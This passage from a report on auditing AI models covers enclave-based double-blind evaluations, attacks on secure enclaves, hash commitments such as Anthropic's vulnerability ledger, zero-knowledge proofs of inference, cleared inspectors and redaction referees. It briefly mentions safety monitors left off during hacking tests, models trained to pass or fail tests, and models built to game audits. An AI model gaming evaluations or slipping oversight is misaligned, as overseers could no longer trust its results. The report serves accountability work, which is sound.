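In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a leading company's private model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The nonprofit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The set-up used a single Nvidia H100 chip, which is modest but more than a trial two years earlier, which had used only GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset.

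Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. The main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

In the pilot, AVERI had to trust Google at several points where the method is supposed to make that unnecessary. Some of Google's software for running the model was proprietary and would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly went ahead without being able to inspect all the code. Google also owned the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The technical report gives neither the number of prompts nor the scores, so it is evidence that the method can work but not that Gemini is safe.

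A cloud company may now be able to cheat without colluding with the chip's manufacturer, although in theory it would have to. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a cheap attack that defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers. The attack needed physical access to the machine, which a cloud company has. Google had little reason to sabotage its own pilot, but an evaluator who distrusts a company should probably insist on a computer housed on someone else's premises.

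Ordinary mistakes can also weaken an enclave's privacy protections. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in the enclaves that process WhatsApp messages for AI features. Eight of them might have let attackers bypass the privacy protections.

A company could also pass a test with one model and give its customers another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having the enclave publish the result in a public log, along with hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, the chip signs a statement that the model's hash matches the one in the log.

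Their prototype ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a small open-weight model. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. Most of the delay came from using general-purpose processors, and newer AI chips with built-in enclaves avoid it. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it in memory. The compressed model answered 51% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59% for the full version, so the audited model was less accurate than the one a customer would want.

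The largest models run on many chips at once, which are harder to secure than a single chip. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that up to eight of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can work together in secure mode, but customers cannot yet verify the software and settings that control the connections between them. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues still ranked the technology fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, ahead of protocols for auditing companies, which came seventh.

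### Fixing a document in advance

A company often can't publish a document now but wants to prove later that it has not changed it. It can do this with a cryptographic commitment. It takes the document *m*, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes only the hash:

*c* = H(*m*, *r*).

It reveals *m* and *r* when the secret no longer matters, and anyone can then recompute *c*. Finding a different document that gives the same hash is practically impossible.

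The random number *r* prevents guessing. Suppose an institute commits to a model's test score, a whole number from 0 to 100. Without *r*, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

Cryptographic commitments could help with the private risk reports that METR compared with public ones. If a company published a hash of the private version on the day it released the public one, a court or regulator that obtained the private version years later could tell whether the company had edited it since.

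Anthropic uses commitments for the software flaws that its models find. When it announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so it could not publish details to support its claims. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published hashes, which take almost no resources to compute, and promised to replace each one with the document it was computed from within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic (2026) reports that its public ledger held 7,349 hashes by 2 November. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629.

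The ledger's main weakness is its dates. Each entry has a "date committed" that comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. The security company VulnCheck noticed several flaws whose fixes seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers may have found those flaws themselves. But to rule out that Anthropic read about such a flaw rather than discovering it, a sceptic needs proof that the hash existed before the fix. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) suggests recording hashes with an outside timestamping service or on a blockchain, which would provide that proof.

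A company can also abuse commitments by committing to two opposite forecasts and revealing only the one that came true. Anthropic limits this by leaving withdrawn entries visible in the ledger. But a commitment cannot show that a document was accurate.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that uses a secret model to decide claims. An auditor approves the model, and the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. With each decision, the company sends the customer a proof that the committed model produced that decision from the customer's data. The customer can check the proof without seeing the model or trusting a chipmaker.

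Until recently, these proofs were impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs in 41 to 59 seconds for a 512-token text and models with a little over a billion parameters. Proof time also rises much more slowly than model size. By a partly estimated calculation, a model with 104 times as many parameters takes only 8.3 times as long. Even so, a minute or two per short text is far too long for a chatbot with millions of users, though it might be acceptable for an insurance claim or an occasional spot check.

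*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster method with a weaker guarantee. The company commits to every step of a calculation, then reveals only selected parts for checking. For a model on which an older method needed 388 seconds, the commitment took about 6 milliseconds. But the proof was about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and its security depends on assumptions about how models behave instead of well-studied cryptography.

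Even perfect proof that a company is running the approved model is of little use if the approval was a mistake. Luck and colleagues showed that a company that knows the audit data in advance can build a model that scores over 99% in the audit and below 30% on new cases of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. To prevent this, auditors should make the company commit to its model before they choose fresh test data, which adds little burden whatever technology they use.

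### Inspectors with clearance

These technical tools work for checks that someone can specify in advance. An enclave can calculate a model's score on a hacking test, but it would not have revealed that OpenAI had left its monitors off during such tests. Discovering that requires a person who can look around and ask questions, as embedded evaluators do.

Gekker and colleagues recommend vetting people specifically for access to sensitive AI capabilities. If inspectors have passed a government security check, a company loses much of its security reason for turning them away. But the government then decides who may inspect, and it could exclude foreigners or its own critics. Inspectors with clearance can still publish their findings. According to CEPA, a think tank, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge Mythos Preview's safety, and it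 published its evaluation within a week.

Bank supervision is the closest established model for a system that gives inspectors wide access and the public limited information. In the United States, government examiners work inside the largest banks and can demand their records. The regulator keeps the examiners' reports and ratings confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run on the bank. The public gets financial figures every quarter in a standard form.

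Revealing dangers only to a regulator can also fail badly, because it depends on the regulator to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Depositors could not see the warnings, and the supervisors had not forced the bank to fix the problems quickly enough.

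AI inspectors would be in a weaker position than bank examiners. A bank needs a licence and cannot refuse an examination, whereas in 2026 most outside evaluators enter AI companies by invitation. Bank examiners also have agreed measures, such as the ratio of a bank's capital to its risky assets. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that AI developers measure risks in different ways, which makes audit results hard to compare. Finally, a government can compensate depositors after a bank fails, but it could not undo a pandemic caused with the help of AI.

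A regulator that holds a company's full report could do more for the public than bank supervisors do, by adding a sentence to the published summary saying whether it considers the summary fair. If a regulator had done this for Anthropic's August risk report, it could have called the public account of research speed misleading without revealing the figures behind it.

### Delays and referees

Evaluators who can publish after a fixed delay don't have to ask the company for permission each time. But the company can still postpone publication if it controls when the delay starts. Anthropic's 135-day delay began when it reported a flaw to the maintainer. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of its models' findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 this way, partly for lack of capacity. A flaw has no deadline until Anthropic reports it. For an evaluator's findings, the delay should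 therefore start on the day the evaluator delivers the report, and be extended only for a weakness that is still unfixed.

Some disputes over redactions will remain, and at present the company usually makes the final decision. Even when Transluce appeals, a committee inside OpenAI's structure has the final say. An independent referee could read the full text in private and rule on each disputed passage. American judges can already do this when someone sues for government records, although they tend to defer to officials on national security.

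A referee for AI would need technical knowledge, a security clearance and no prospect of working for either side, and few people have all three. The process should also have a rule for late decisions, and a sensible one would be to keep passages secret if the company cited security and publish them if it cited only commercial reasons. This would give companies a reason to overuse the security label, so the referee should publish how often it rejects each company's claims.

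### A written record of one decision

Even with these tools, people still have to decide, but they can write down their reasons in a form that others can challenge. For example, a public institute might have a test of 300 hacking tasks and announce that a new model solved 120 of them. A university group might then ask the institute to publish the whole test.

| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
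| Request | Publish all 300 tasks with their solutions, so that others can check the result. |
| Effect on trustworthiness | Better, because anyone could repeat the test. |
| Effect on security | Worse, because the solutions would help attackers. Forty tasks use flaws that many systems still have. |
| Effect on safety | Unclear. More people could find mistakes in the test, but developers could train models to pass or fail it. |
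| Who gains | The university group, other researchers, and the public if the result is wrong. |
| Who loses | Owners of unfixed systems, who had no part in the decision. |
| Options rejected | Publishing everything, which nobody could reverse. Publishing only the score, which nobody could check. Publishing half the tasks, which would still give away 150 solutions. |
| Decision | Publish the scoring rules, a short description of each task and 20 old tasks. Publish a commitment to the rest. Let vetted researchers run models on the full test in an enclave. |
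| Who decided | A named panel of five, by four votes to one, with the dissenter's reasons attached. |
| Review | In 12 months, or as soon as an open-weight model solves 120 tasks. |

Publishing half the tasks is reasonable for some tests. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a set of over 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. A prompt that asks for something harmful reveals very little by itself, whereas each task in the institute's test includes a working attack.

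The trigger for an early review exists because hiding the solutions protects fewer people once an open-weight model can find as many. Without the trigger, officials could easily leave the restriction in place out of habit.

The record makes some mistakes easier to catch. A reader who knows that maintainers have since fixed the 40 flaws can ask for an earlier review, and the owners of unfixed systems can complain that nobody consulted them. Part of the record, such as the list of the 40 flaws, may have to stay secret, but the institute could include that list in its commitment.

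Under this decision, the university group still has to trust the enclave's manufacturer to have built the chip properly, the institute to vet researchers fairly and the panel to have described the dangers honestly. That may be an improvement, because the group could choose a different chipmaker and the panel members have put their names to their decision. But someone who trusts neither the manufacturer nor the government will find the compromise little better than a refusal.

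The dissenter on the panel might accept every fact in the table and still disagree with her colleagues because she thinks open science is worth a somewhat higher risk of break-ins. Setting a minimum level for each aim in advance would narrow that disagreement, but the panel would first have to agree on the minimums. Better hardware can reduce how much openness they must give up for a given amount of security, but they would still have to decide how much to give up. That is a judgement about other people's interests, and the owners of the unfixed systems have as good a claim to take part in it as the researchers do.
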